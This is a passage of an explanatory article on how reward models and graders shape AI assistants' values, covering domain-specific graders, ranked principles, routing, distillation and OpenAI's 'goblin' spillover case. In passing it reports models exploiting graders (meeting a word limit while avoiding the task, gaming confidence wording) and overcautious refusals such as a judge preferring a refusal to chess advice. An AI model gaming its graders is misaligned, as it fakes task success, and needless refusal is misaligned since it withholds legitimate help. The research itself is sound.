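The argument from roles also gives only limited support to domain-specific graders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think context-specific rewards may be adequate for systems of limited scope. For a general-purpose assistant, they describe this approach as solving several narrow problems and "stitching together the answers". They would instead train the assistant towards the ideal of a good assistant, which recognizes that it may not know what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, and respects other people's values as well as the user's.

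The argument most clearly supports separate reward models for narrow tools. A general assistant like ChatGPT has the same role in medicine and small talk, so in its case the argument points towards a common standard that leaves room for differences between tasks.

### Repairing one grader at a time

Separate graders are also easier to repair. Motif's abstention specialist could have earned a reward of 0.333 by leaving answers unfinished, if the judge counted those as declining to answer. The team closed this loophole by giving empty and incomplete answers zero without sending them to the judge. To control length in Korean chat, the team gave the highest reward to answers of 512 to 1,023 tokens (words or parts of words) and less to anything shorter or longer. With separate graders, this rule doesn't have to apply to mathematical proofs, where it would make little sense.

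With a single preference model, Anthropic had to change the balance of prompts in the whole training run to make its early assistant less evasive. A developer who uses domain-specific graders can change the faulty one and retrain the specialist that depends on it. Xiaomi's team says its design also lets developers add new specialists without restructuring the whole pipeline.

Only the repair to the grader is confined to one domain. Users still talk to one assistant with one set of parameters, so the developer has to combine the specialists again and check that the change hasn't affected anything else.

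### Skills and values

Most of the specialists in these reports were trained for skills rather than values. Eight of Upstage's twelve cover reasoning, coding and tool use, and most of the published results measure the same things. Xiaomi's team compares its final assistant with its best teachers on twelve tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, writing, search and tool use. None of the tests measures safety, although one of the teachers was trained for it. A mathematics specialist and a coding specialist seldom conflict over how frank to be with a frightened person, so combining them successfully is little evidence of whether an assistant with separate medical and companion graders would have consistent values.

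AA-Omniscience, which tests both factual recall and whether a model avoids unsupported answers, offers some evidence about conduct. Motif 3 scored 71.6 for not making things up, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 5.9 despite knowing more of the answers. Motif 3 may therefore have kept what its abstention specialist learned. But the models differ in many other ways, and two of the other four in Motif's comparison scored higher than Motif 3. The result also covers only one quality, not how the assistant weighs it against others.

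When developers divide values between graders, they can remove the trade-off between those values. For R1, DeepSeek trained a second reward model on 106,000 labelled examples to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scored the answer. Helpfulness therefore had effectively no weight on safety prompts, so a blunt refusal could earn much the same reward as a careful, useful reply.

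The line between skills and values is also less clear than this objection suggests, because graders for skills can contain trade-offs. Suppose one of Motif's specialists answers a question correctly with probability p and is otherwise wrong. Under the abstention grader, answering scores p on average and declining scores 0.333, so answering is the better choice only when p is above 0.333. The tool-use grader gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so giving up never scores higher than trying.

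Both rules may be reasonable where they apply. A failed command in a test environment does very little harm, while a false statement can mislead someone. But a user working on a hospital's software might ask mid-session whether a certain library is safe for patient records. Sending such questions to the tool-use specialist during training encourages the assistant to guess, while sending them to the abstention specialist encourages it to admit that it doesn't know.

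## The case for shared principles with specialised graders

Motif's tool-use and abstention graders clash because each sets its own penalty for a wrong answer. A developer can try to avoid such clashes by writing down its values once and letting the graders differ only in how they check an answer. A program would still run the code and a judge model would still read the advice, but both would apply the same priorities. This approach is attractive because domains clearly need different checks, but it is much less clear that a general assistant needs different values in each.

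### Five principles in three tiers

The developer Reflection used this approach to train its Beam model's conduct. *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks five principles in three tiers. Safety and identity (remaining an AI assistant whatever the user says) are invariants, which no instruction can override. Accuracy and instruction following are commitments, which the model should always try to uphold. Helpfulness, which covers matters such as thoroughness and style, is a default that applies unless someone asks for something different.

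Reflection trained one copy of the model on all five principles, then merged it with a second copy trained mainly for coding and reasoning. Each principle had its own graders.

| Principle | Tier | What shapes or grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Invariant | Targeted training on the company's safety guidelines |
| Identity | Invariant | A judge model, on sincere questions and on attempts to change the identity |
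| Accuracy from memory | Commitment | A judge model that has the correct answer: 1 if right, 0.5 for declining, 0 if wrong |
| Accuracy about supplied documents | Commitment | Judges that check each claim and whether the answer meets the request; on some tasks, a program |
| Instruction following | Commitment | A program and a judge that must both approve, or a rubric on which every criterion must pass |
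| Helpfulness | Default | A generative reward model that compares the answer with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes |

The graders differ for practical reasons. When a program alone checked instructions such as a word limit, the model met the limit but avoided the task, so Reflection added a judge. Judges became less reliable as documents got longer, so the company also generated documents from a database, which let a program work out the right answers.

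The accuracy grader originally had five levels and gave more credit for confident correct answers than for hedged ones. The policy learned to exploit the way the grader inferred confidence from wording, so Reflection switched to three levels. Reflection could make all these repairs without changing what it meant by accuracy or where accuracy ranked.

Some evidence suggests that the accuracy training made behaviour more consistent. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers when reasoning at length to 41% of the test questions it declined when reasoning briefly, compared with 12% afterwards. Its willingness to guess therefore depended much less on reasoning length, which users may choose for unrelated reasons. But this is one trade-off on one kind of question, and it doesn't show that the model weighs accuracy the same way in different domains.

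### What the ranking settles

A strict ranking is an extreme rate of exchange, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a breach of safety. It resolves conflicts between tiers, so Beam keeps its identity when a user tells it to forget that it is an AI, but gives one-line answers when a user wants them, because thoroughness is only a default.

For the biopsy message, the ranking rules out a comforting falsehood because accuracy outranks a pleasant tone. But it doesn't determine whether the assistant should open by explaining "invasive" or by expressing sympathy, since both answers can be accurate. The helpfulness grader, which has tone as one of its nine attributes, makes that choice.

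The ranking also doesn't settle conflicts within a tier. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user with half an hour before a board meeting wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. This request sets accuracy against instruction following, which are both commitments under Beam's principles.

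A larger problem is that the rewards Reflection describes don't weight principles by their rank. Each grader scores its own set of prompts, and GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. On a helpfulness prompt, the judge gives one overall verdict on nine attributes, which include safety and correctness alongside qualities such as focus and clarity. How much principles from the top two tiers count in grading for the bottom tier therefore depends on the judge.

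Reflection calibrated this judge to human ratings, but people's priorities changed during the project. They cared most about coverage of the request when rating weak early versions, and more about focus when rating later ones. The ratings probably also contained little information about difficult trade-offs. A single factor, which Reflection interprets as general quality, dominated them and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. This suggests the answers people preferred were usually better in most respects.

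Different graders can reward the same principle differently. Beam's accuracy reward favours answering only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. The same copy of the model also trained on tool-use tasks that, like Motif's, give no reward for admitting failure, unless a task's criteria call for it. Adding "be accurate" to both graders wouldn't remove this difference.

Reflection describes safety as a rule without exceptions, but in the company's tests the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. A developer could enforce the ranking more directly by giving zero to any unsafe or false answer, whatever its other scores, but the safety and accuracy graders would then have to check every answer in addition to its own grader. Reflection did something similar on a small scale when it multiplied the helpfulness reward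 by a penalty for needless follow-up questions, which had spread from the tool-use tasks.

### Weights that change with the prompt

Instead of building many graders, a developer can build one that scores many attributes and changes their weights to suit the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model called ArmoRM to do this. It first predicts how an answer would be rated on 19 attributes, including honesty, correctness, safety and the readability of code. A small second network, the gating network, takes the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is a weighted sum:

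R(x, y) = g₁(x) r′₁(x, y) + g₂(x) r′₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, gᵢ is the weight on attribute i and r′ᵢ is the answer's adjusted rating on that attribute. Most raw ratings rose with the length of the answer, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity, and chose λᵢ so that the adjusted rating no longer correlated with verbosity. They then kept the ratings fixed and trained the gating network on pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

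A gating network could reproduce both graders from the biopsy example. If it gave candour a weight of 0.75 and comfort 0.25 on medical prompts, the blunt answer would score 0.75 and the softened one 0.575. If it gave candour one third and comfort two thirds in companion chat, the blunt answer would score 0.33 and the softened one 0.70, reversing the order. ArmoRM's design therefore doesn't guarantee consistent values, and neither does a single preference model.

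Unlike a plain preference model, ArmoRM has explicit weights that a developer can inspect. The developer can put the same question in a medical setting and in a companion app, and check whether the gating network gives candour the same weight in both.

ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, also performed well for its size. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat (from 65.1 to 76.8), while scores on ordinary chat fell slightly. But ArmoRM was trained on detailed ratings and also has a gating network, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

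The weights are informative only if each rating measures what its name suggests, and graders may define the same principle differently. ArmoRM, for example, has two ratings for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them apart because human annotators in the United States supplied one and GPT-4 supplied the other, under different rubrics.

An informal audit posted online tested whether each of ArmoRM's 19 ratings could predict which answers people preferred. Only one passed on Anthropic's published comparisons, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people rated for five qualities. This is weak evidence, because some ratings in the audit, such as engagement and depth, are not among the 19 in the model's documentation.

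The audit's main test was also unfair to some ratings. A verbosity rating can measure length perfectly and still fail to predict preferences if people don't prefer longer answers. The audit found that this rating was right 95% of the time on pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. Pairs that vary one quality and hold the others nearly constant test a label's accuracy much better.

### Telling the grader the context

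A developer can also keep one preference model and state the context as part of its input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many comparisons have no right answer until someone specifies who is asking and why. The better explanation of why the sky is blue depends on whether the reader is a physicist or five years old. They show that a preference model's error can't exceed the sum of two parts:

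|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Δ is the true difference in value between two answers, and Δ̂ is the model's estimate of it. c is the real context, and ĉ is the context the model assumes. The first part is the error the model would make even if it knew the context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong context.

If a grader judges well once it knows the context, what remains is to identify that context. For the biopsy message, that means determining whether someone using a companion app wants medical information. Routing requires solving the same problem, but with a grader, a developer can write the answer in a sentence that other people can read and dispute.

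To test the idea, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to create pairs of answers whose ranking reverses with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and one about the food industry is better for a business competition. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters, with and without extra training on such pairs, agreed with the correct or human choice.

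| Test | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Extra training, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing pairs, context given as a criterion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversing pairs, context given as a scenario | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| RewardBench | 81.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users' choices), context guessed | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context inferred from the user's choice | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

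The reversing pairs were designed to be easy to judge once the context was known. The last row also overstates the gain, because GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which answer the user had chosen. When GPT-4 had to guess the context from the prompt and the two answers, the gain almost disappeared, which suggests that finding the right context is harder in practice than judging the answers with it.

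Stating the context doesn't ensure a model will use it. Pitis and colleagues told the original model that they were collecting bad examples and that it should rate poor answers higher. If it had followed the instruction, it should have agreed with users' choices on well under half of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, but it agreed on 64.8%. Extra training reduced this to 51.8%. *RewardAnything* (2025), which trains a reward model to follow whatever written principles it receives, finds that existing reward models generalise poorly to new principles.

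Longer descriptions create a different difficulty because irrelevant statements can make a model less accurate. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six judges and reward models could pick the answer a given user would prefer, using profiles built from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral and cultural attitudes. A full profile contained about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their preferred style. The best model chose correctly about 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with more than 99% with only the relevant statements.

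The researchers kept only test items that a strong model answered perfectly when given the relevant statements, so the high figure partly reflects how they built the test. The 25-point gap still shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models tended to follow the style, even when the profile contained only four statements of each kind. Without a profile, the models leaned towards secular values.

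These were profiles of users, not a developer's principles, but a grader given a long statement of values may well have the same trouble. This is an argument for specialised rubrics, since a medical rubric can give the judge the two or three principles that matter for a diagnosis instead of making it find them among hundreds. But someone has to derive each rubric from the shared document, and two people could derive rubrics that weigh candour differently.

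### Whether written principles produce agreement

So far, written principles seem to reveal disagreement between graders more than they remove it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract lists of principles from three preference datasets. They applied each list in two ways. Either a judge model read the whole list and picked an answer, or a model voted on each principle separately and the majority won. The two methods agreed on 73% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Both used the same principles, but a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them.

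Rewriting vague principles using examples where they had failed, and discarding weak ones early, raised agreement to 78%, but agreement between models barely changed. When two different models both marked a principle as applicable, they picked the same answer about 72% of the time before the changes and 73% after. A single model that judged the same cases twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore occurs even with a single model, and using the same judge in every domain would not remove it.

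Zhang and colleagues found similar disagreement over a developer's own document, which should be clearer than these principles that models extracted from data. They gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and had them judge whether answers complied. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday requests.

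The disagreements between models helped locate faults in the spec. Where five OpenAI models gave similar answers to a scenario, all five broke the spec in 0.7% of cases. Where their answers differed most, all five broke it in 9.7% of cases, and many of these cases involved principles that contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way. A developer that knows where to look can fix a contradiction in a document, but the same contradiction is much harder to find when it is spread across thousands of preference labels.

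Such repairs can increase agreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two methods from law. They rewrote ambiguous rules, as legislators and agencies do, and separately gave judge models instructions on how to interpret rules, as courts do. Both methods made a panel of models significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. One example is the rule "minimize harm", which a model might apply only to physical injury or also to distress. A developer that settled this point would also settle part of what its assistant should tell the person with the biopsy letter.

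Some disagreement between graders is harmless. *SpecEval* (2025) finds that some judges are consistently stricter than others when they apply the same specification. Under GRPO, this strictness makes no difference if it lowers every answer's score by the same amount. It matters more when a judge can only pass or fail an answer, as with several of Beam's graders, because it then changes which answers earn a reward. Judges that rank the same two answers differently are a problem in either case.

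Agreement between graders may not be enough either. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured which principles people favoured when principles conflicted in two safety datasets. Reward models fine-tuned on those people's choices could closely reproduce their priorities, but language models trained with human feedback did not reliably do so. An assistant may therefore weigh values differently from the graders that trained it, even if the graders all agree.

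## Whether one model can judge as accurately as specialists

A judge shared across every domain can be less accurate than judges trained for a single domain. An experiment from October 2026 measured this loss of accuracy and found that much of it depends on how the developer trains the shared judge.

### Three specialists and two ways to combine them

*RM-OPD*, from researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, compares generative reward models with 7 billion parameters. Each model reads a request and two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. The team gathered about 74,000 labelled pairs of answers, split almost evenly among mathematics, code and safety.

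The team trained one specialist judge per domain with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. A mixed judge received the same kind of reward on all the pairs shuffled together. A distilled judge learned from the specialists instead of the labels, through on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own writing with a teacher's probabilities as the guide. (Developers use the same technique to merge specialist policies.)

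The student wrote eight critiques of each pair, and a router used the pair's domain label to send them to the matching specialist. For each token in a critique, the specialist calculated the probability q that it would have written the same token at that point. The training signal compares this with the student's own probability p:

signal = log q − log p

If the student gave the word "incorrect" a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1, the signal is about −0.7, and training makes the word less likely. The distilled judge gets a signal like this for every token, while the mixed judge gets one reward for a whole critique, which can run to thousands of tokens. That single reward doesn't show which steps were sound.

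The table shows the accuracy of judges built from the same small DeepSeek reasoning model, averaged over four test sets.

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Mixed judge, mathematics and code only | 84.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Mixed judge, all three domains | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
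| Distilled judge, all three domains | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |

The mixed judge scores below the specialists in all three domains, by about five points in mathematics. The distilled judge comes within a point of them in mathematics and code and beats them in safety. It too has only one set of parameters, so a single network of this size has enough capacity for all three skills.

Training only on mathematics and code made the model four points worse at judging safety. But training only on safety raised its RewardBench accuracy in mathematics from 86.6% to 92.6% and in code from 86.8% to 93.8%, slightly above the code specialist's 93.4%. Some of what a judge learns is probably general, such as how to compare two answers and reach a verdict, but safety seems to need its own training examples.

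The team attributes the mixed judge's losses partly to interference. For each domain, the gradient g gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases the error fastest, and training moves the other way. After one small step on mixed data, the error in domain e changes by approximately

−η (λₑ‖gₑ‖² + the sum over other domains d of λ_d gₑ·g_d)

where η is the step size and λ is each domain's weight. The first term always reduces the error. The product gₑ·g_d is negative when two domains pull the parameters in conflicting directions, and then progress in one undoes some progress in the other. Adding safety to the mix cost the mixed judge three points in mathematics but cost the distilled judge only one.

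In one test question, a user asks for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". The mixed judge preferred a refusal that recommended sportsmanship, while the distilled judge preferred advice to control the center and attack. A policy trained against the mixed judge could learn to refuse harmless requests over a single word such as "destroying".

The distilled judge had two kinds of help that the mixed judge did not. First, mathematical critiques made up 63% of its training text and safety critiques only 15%, so the team reweighted the domains to count equally. Without this step, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety. Second, the specialists saw written criteria for their domain while they scored the student's critiques. The safety criteria, for instance, warned against rewarding needless refusals. These criteria added 1.7 points to the distilled judge's overall accuracy,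 enough to put it ahead of the specialists that taught it. Without them it would have scored about 77.8%, above the mixed judge's 76.2% but below the specialists' 79.1%.

The starting model also matters. When the team repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, the specialists averaged 77.4% across 16 test sets, the distilled judge 75.4% and the mixed judge 71.5%. Distillation beat mixed training in both experiments but matched the specialists only in the first.

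The specialists' scores also depend on someone sorting every prompt into the correct domain. The distilled judge needs no domain label after training, which is an advantage for prompts that fall between domains. However, each training prompt went to only one specialist, and *RM-OPD* acknowledges that the distilled judge may learn to ignore criteria that matter when a prompt belongs to two domains. None of the training data covered open conversation, where candour and comfort most often conflict. On one test of chat, the starting model scored 59.4%, the mixed judge 58.1% and the distilled judge 61.0%.

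### Different leaders in different domains

Public reward models also have uneven strengths. RewardBench 2, the test set with the rainbow question, has 1,865 prompts across six domains. In most domains, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model, had the highest average score, 84.1%, but led in only two of the six domains.

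| Domain | Highest score among the top models | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 87.2 (LMUnit, 72 billion parameters) | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 89.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 77.6 |
| Safety | 96.9 (an older Skywork model) | 96.7 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 98.4 |
| Several correct answers | 90.6 (LMUnit, 70 billion parameters) | 81.2 |

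The judges in the table are nearly all general-purpose, so it doesn't show that a narrow judge would do better. In the researchers' own training runs, one public collection of preferences helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another with factuality, but training on both gave a higher average than either alone for every starting model they tried. In mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the preference data. Judges built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat judges built on Llama models ten times the size.

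A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good training either. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the benchmark predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good assistants if they came from the same model lineage as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Some of the highest scorers didn't meet these conditions and often didn't improve the policy at all. They advise developers to copy a top model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

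So small differences in judge accuracy matter less than they seem to. The two- or three-point gap between a mixed judge and a specialist in code might not affect the assistant. A developer who picks the best available grader for each domain, from several model families, could end up with a worse assistant than a developer who trains a single decent grader from the policy's own base model.

### Choosing a reward model for each pair of answers

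A developer can also keep several general reward models and let an algorithm choose between them during training. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which the algorithm has to learn which reward model works best while using them. Always using the one with the best record so far risks missing a better one, but trying the others takes time.

Their system, LASER, chooses one reward model for each batch of prompts. It gives each candidate k the score

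c·θₖ + α √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c)

and picks the highest. Here c is a list of numbers that summarises the batch, and θₖ holds learned weights that predict how useful candidate k will be on it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when candidate k has seldom worked on similar batches (Aₖ keeps that record), and α sets the size of the bonus. The chosen model decides which answers are better, and the policy trains on those decisions.

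On three reasoning tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LASER scored 1.45 points higher on average than one trained with the best single reward model. It scored 2.67 points higher than one trained on the combined scores of all the reward models, and took about half as long to train.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, identify weaknesses in this design. Prompts in the same batch may need different reward models, the algorithm starts with no knowledge about them, and in their tests it often settled on one candidate after a few batches. Their system, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers.

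Its offline part learns before the policy's training begins. The researchers ran four small reward models on about 50,000 labeled answer pairs and recorded which ones chose correctly. A small language model then learned to predict, from the prompt and both answers, which reward model to trust. It learned mainly from pairs where one reward model was right and another wrong. The training used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the reward models as if they were competing answers.

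The online part adjusts these predictions during training. For each reward model, it keeps a range of plausible weights, centred at first on the offline estimate. For every new pair, it draws one set of weights at random from each range and uses the reward model with the highest predicted value. Each range narrows as evidence about that model comes in, so a rarely used model still has a wide range and sometimes gets a predicted value high enough to be chosen.

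| What judged the answers | AlpacaEval 2 (wins against the starting model) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model for each test | 61.9% | 74.5% | 57.0% |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8% | 74.2% | 56.7% |
| Ensemble that discounts disputed pairs | 61.7% | 74.3% | 56.4% |
| LASER | 60.5% | 74.0% | 56.4% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 75.7% | 57.4% |

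Across these and two more conversation tests, BayesianRouter beat the best single reward model by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The gain is small, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which single model was best. The router also calls only one reward model per pair, while a vote calls four. LASER fell short of the best single model on all five tests, which casts some doubt on how far its original results generalise.

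The router also performed worse on unfamiliar material. On new pairs from one of the datasets it had learned from, the offline part chose a reward model that was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the gap was only 87.9% to 87.7%. In mathematics it scored 86.8%, while one of the four reward models scored 90.1%, so always using that model for mathematics would have worked better. These figures leave out pairs that all four reward models got wrong. Prompts at the boundary between domains, where a developer most needs the router to choose well, are likely to be unfamiliar too.

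Live training doesn't supply correct labels, so both systems judge a reward model's usefulness by the policy's training loss, which is low when the policy easily separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A low loss doesn't mean the reward model is right, because a policy that already leans towards polished answers will easily learn from a reward model with the same bias. In a simulation with known labels, the online part raised the share of correct verdicts only from 87.9% to 88.2%.

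Neither system checks whether its reward models weigh values the same way. Because BayesianRouter draws its weights at random, it could send the same two answers about a biopsy to a reward model that favors candor one time and to one that favors comfort the next. The policy would then learn a mix of the two preferences in proportions that nobody chose.

### Preferences that depend on the request

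RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether it can tell which of several acceptable answers suits a particular request. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, they generated a request that made it the best choice. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants precise legal wording, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

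The best of 24 reward-model configurations chose correctly between two answers 70.0% of the time and picked the best of four 49.3% of the time. One 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 78.4 on RewardBench 2 but picked the best of four only 49.2% of the time in this test. Judging whether an answer is good is evidently a different skill from judging whether it matches what someone asked for.

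Zhou and Li also reworded each request twice without changing its meaning. The same Skywork model ranked all four answers in the same order for all three versions only 58.0% of the time. A much larger Qwen model, asked to rank the four answers together, was about as accurate but kept the same order only 16.3% of the time. This measure is strict, since swapping the two worst answers counts as a change. Still, one reward model can rank the same answers differently when only the wording of the request changes, so using a single model doesn't guarantee even this basic consistency.

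RMGAP tests style. Language models wrote its requests and answers, and its safety questions sound dangerous but are harmless. A model that can't reliably match a tone to a request may also struggle to tell a patient who wants figures from one who wants company, but RMGAP doesn't measure that.

### One label or two

A judge's accuracy also depends on what question its labelers answered. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected two kinds of labels on the same pairs of answers. Annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4, marked which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. They also gave an overall preference that weighed the two.

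Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can preserve information that an overall preference loses. In one example, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database, and both answers comply. The annotators judged one answer more helpful and the other less harmful. A single label would show only which answer they preferred overall.

The researchers trained three Llama-based models with each form of label. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version.

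| Model | Single label: helpfulness | Single label: harmlessness | Separate labels: helpfulness | Separate labels: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every comparison, but the training methods differed as well. The single labels trained one reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning. The separate labels trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, and the cost model also learned from labels that marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The policy then maximised, in simplified form,

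(helpfulness − λ × harm) / (1 + λ)

where λ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training to keep harm within a limit. The improvement could come from the separate labels, the extra safety labels or the adjustable weight.

Separate reward models for helpfulness and harm can impose a more uniform trade-off than one reward model trained on overall preferences, as long as each measures its own quality the same way across topics. When annotators give a single overall label, they decide how much harm to accept for a gain in helpfulness, and their decision may vary by topic. With two models, λ in the formula sets that rate, which at any point in training is the same for every prompt.

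### Accurate judges that disagree about values

A grader's accuracy reveals little about how it makes trade-offs. In the biopsy example, the medical and companion graders disagree only when the franker answer is less comforting by between 0.5 and 3 units for each extra unit of candour.

When one answer is both franker and kinder than the other, the two graders always agree. Benchmarks tend to use pairs like this, where one answer is plainly better, because each verdict must be clearly right or wrong. Both graders could get every such pair right.

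If doctors label the medical pairs and value candour, while users of companion apps label the chat pairs and value comfort, each grader can score 100% against its own labels and still rank the two biopsy answers in opposite orders. Only a test that gives both graders the same pairs would reveal this disagreement. Adding harder pairs to each domain's own test wouldn't necessarily do so.

Distilling the two graders into one judge wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, because a judge that matched the graders more accurately would also reproduce their disagreement more closely.

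## Whether behaviour rewarded in one domain stays there

Domain-specific graders usually still train a single policy, so behaviour rewarded in one domain can appear in another where it was never rewarded. This is called spillover, and it can be a nuisance or a benefit.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how ChatGPT picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" option prompted the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. OpenAI trained this personality with a reward that applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward was in effect a domain-specific grader. The reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors containing creatures.

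OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

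A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". They therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, so the prompt alone could have caused this pattern. To check whether the reward contributed, OpenAI compared answers the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

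That still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary chat. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A proportional rise is easy to miss when the starting rate is low. If mentions tripled everywhere, for example, the share of answers containing the words might go from 1% to 3% with the prompt but only from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

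The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as training data, so once the reward had made creature words more common, some answers containing them became fine-tuning examples. Imitating these examples made the words even more likely, with no reward involved. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

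OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to the agent's prompt as a stopgap. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

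The case is good evidence that a reward can affect behaviour outside its own domain, but OpenAI inferred the cause from patterns in its training records. A repeat run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test. The records also don't show how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much from reused answers. A stray mention of a goblin does little harm to an answer, so there was little reason for other graders to penalise it. Graders would probably penalise a shift from candour towards comfort more, at least those that check facts.

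The case isn't an argument for a single preference model either, because a single model with the same flaw would have rewarded goblins in every conversation. The better argument for a single model is that it might never have developed the flaw, since most of its training comparisons would have had nothing to do with sounding playful.

### How a narrow reward has a broad effect

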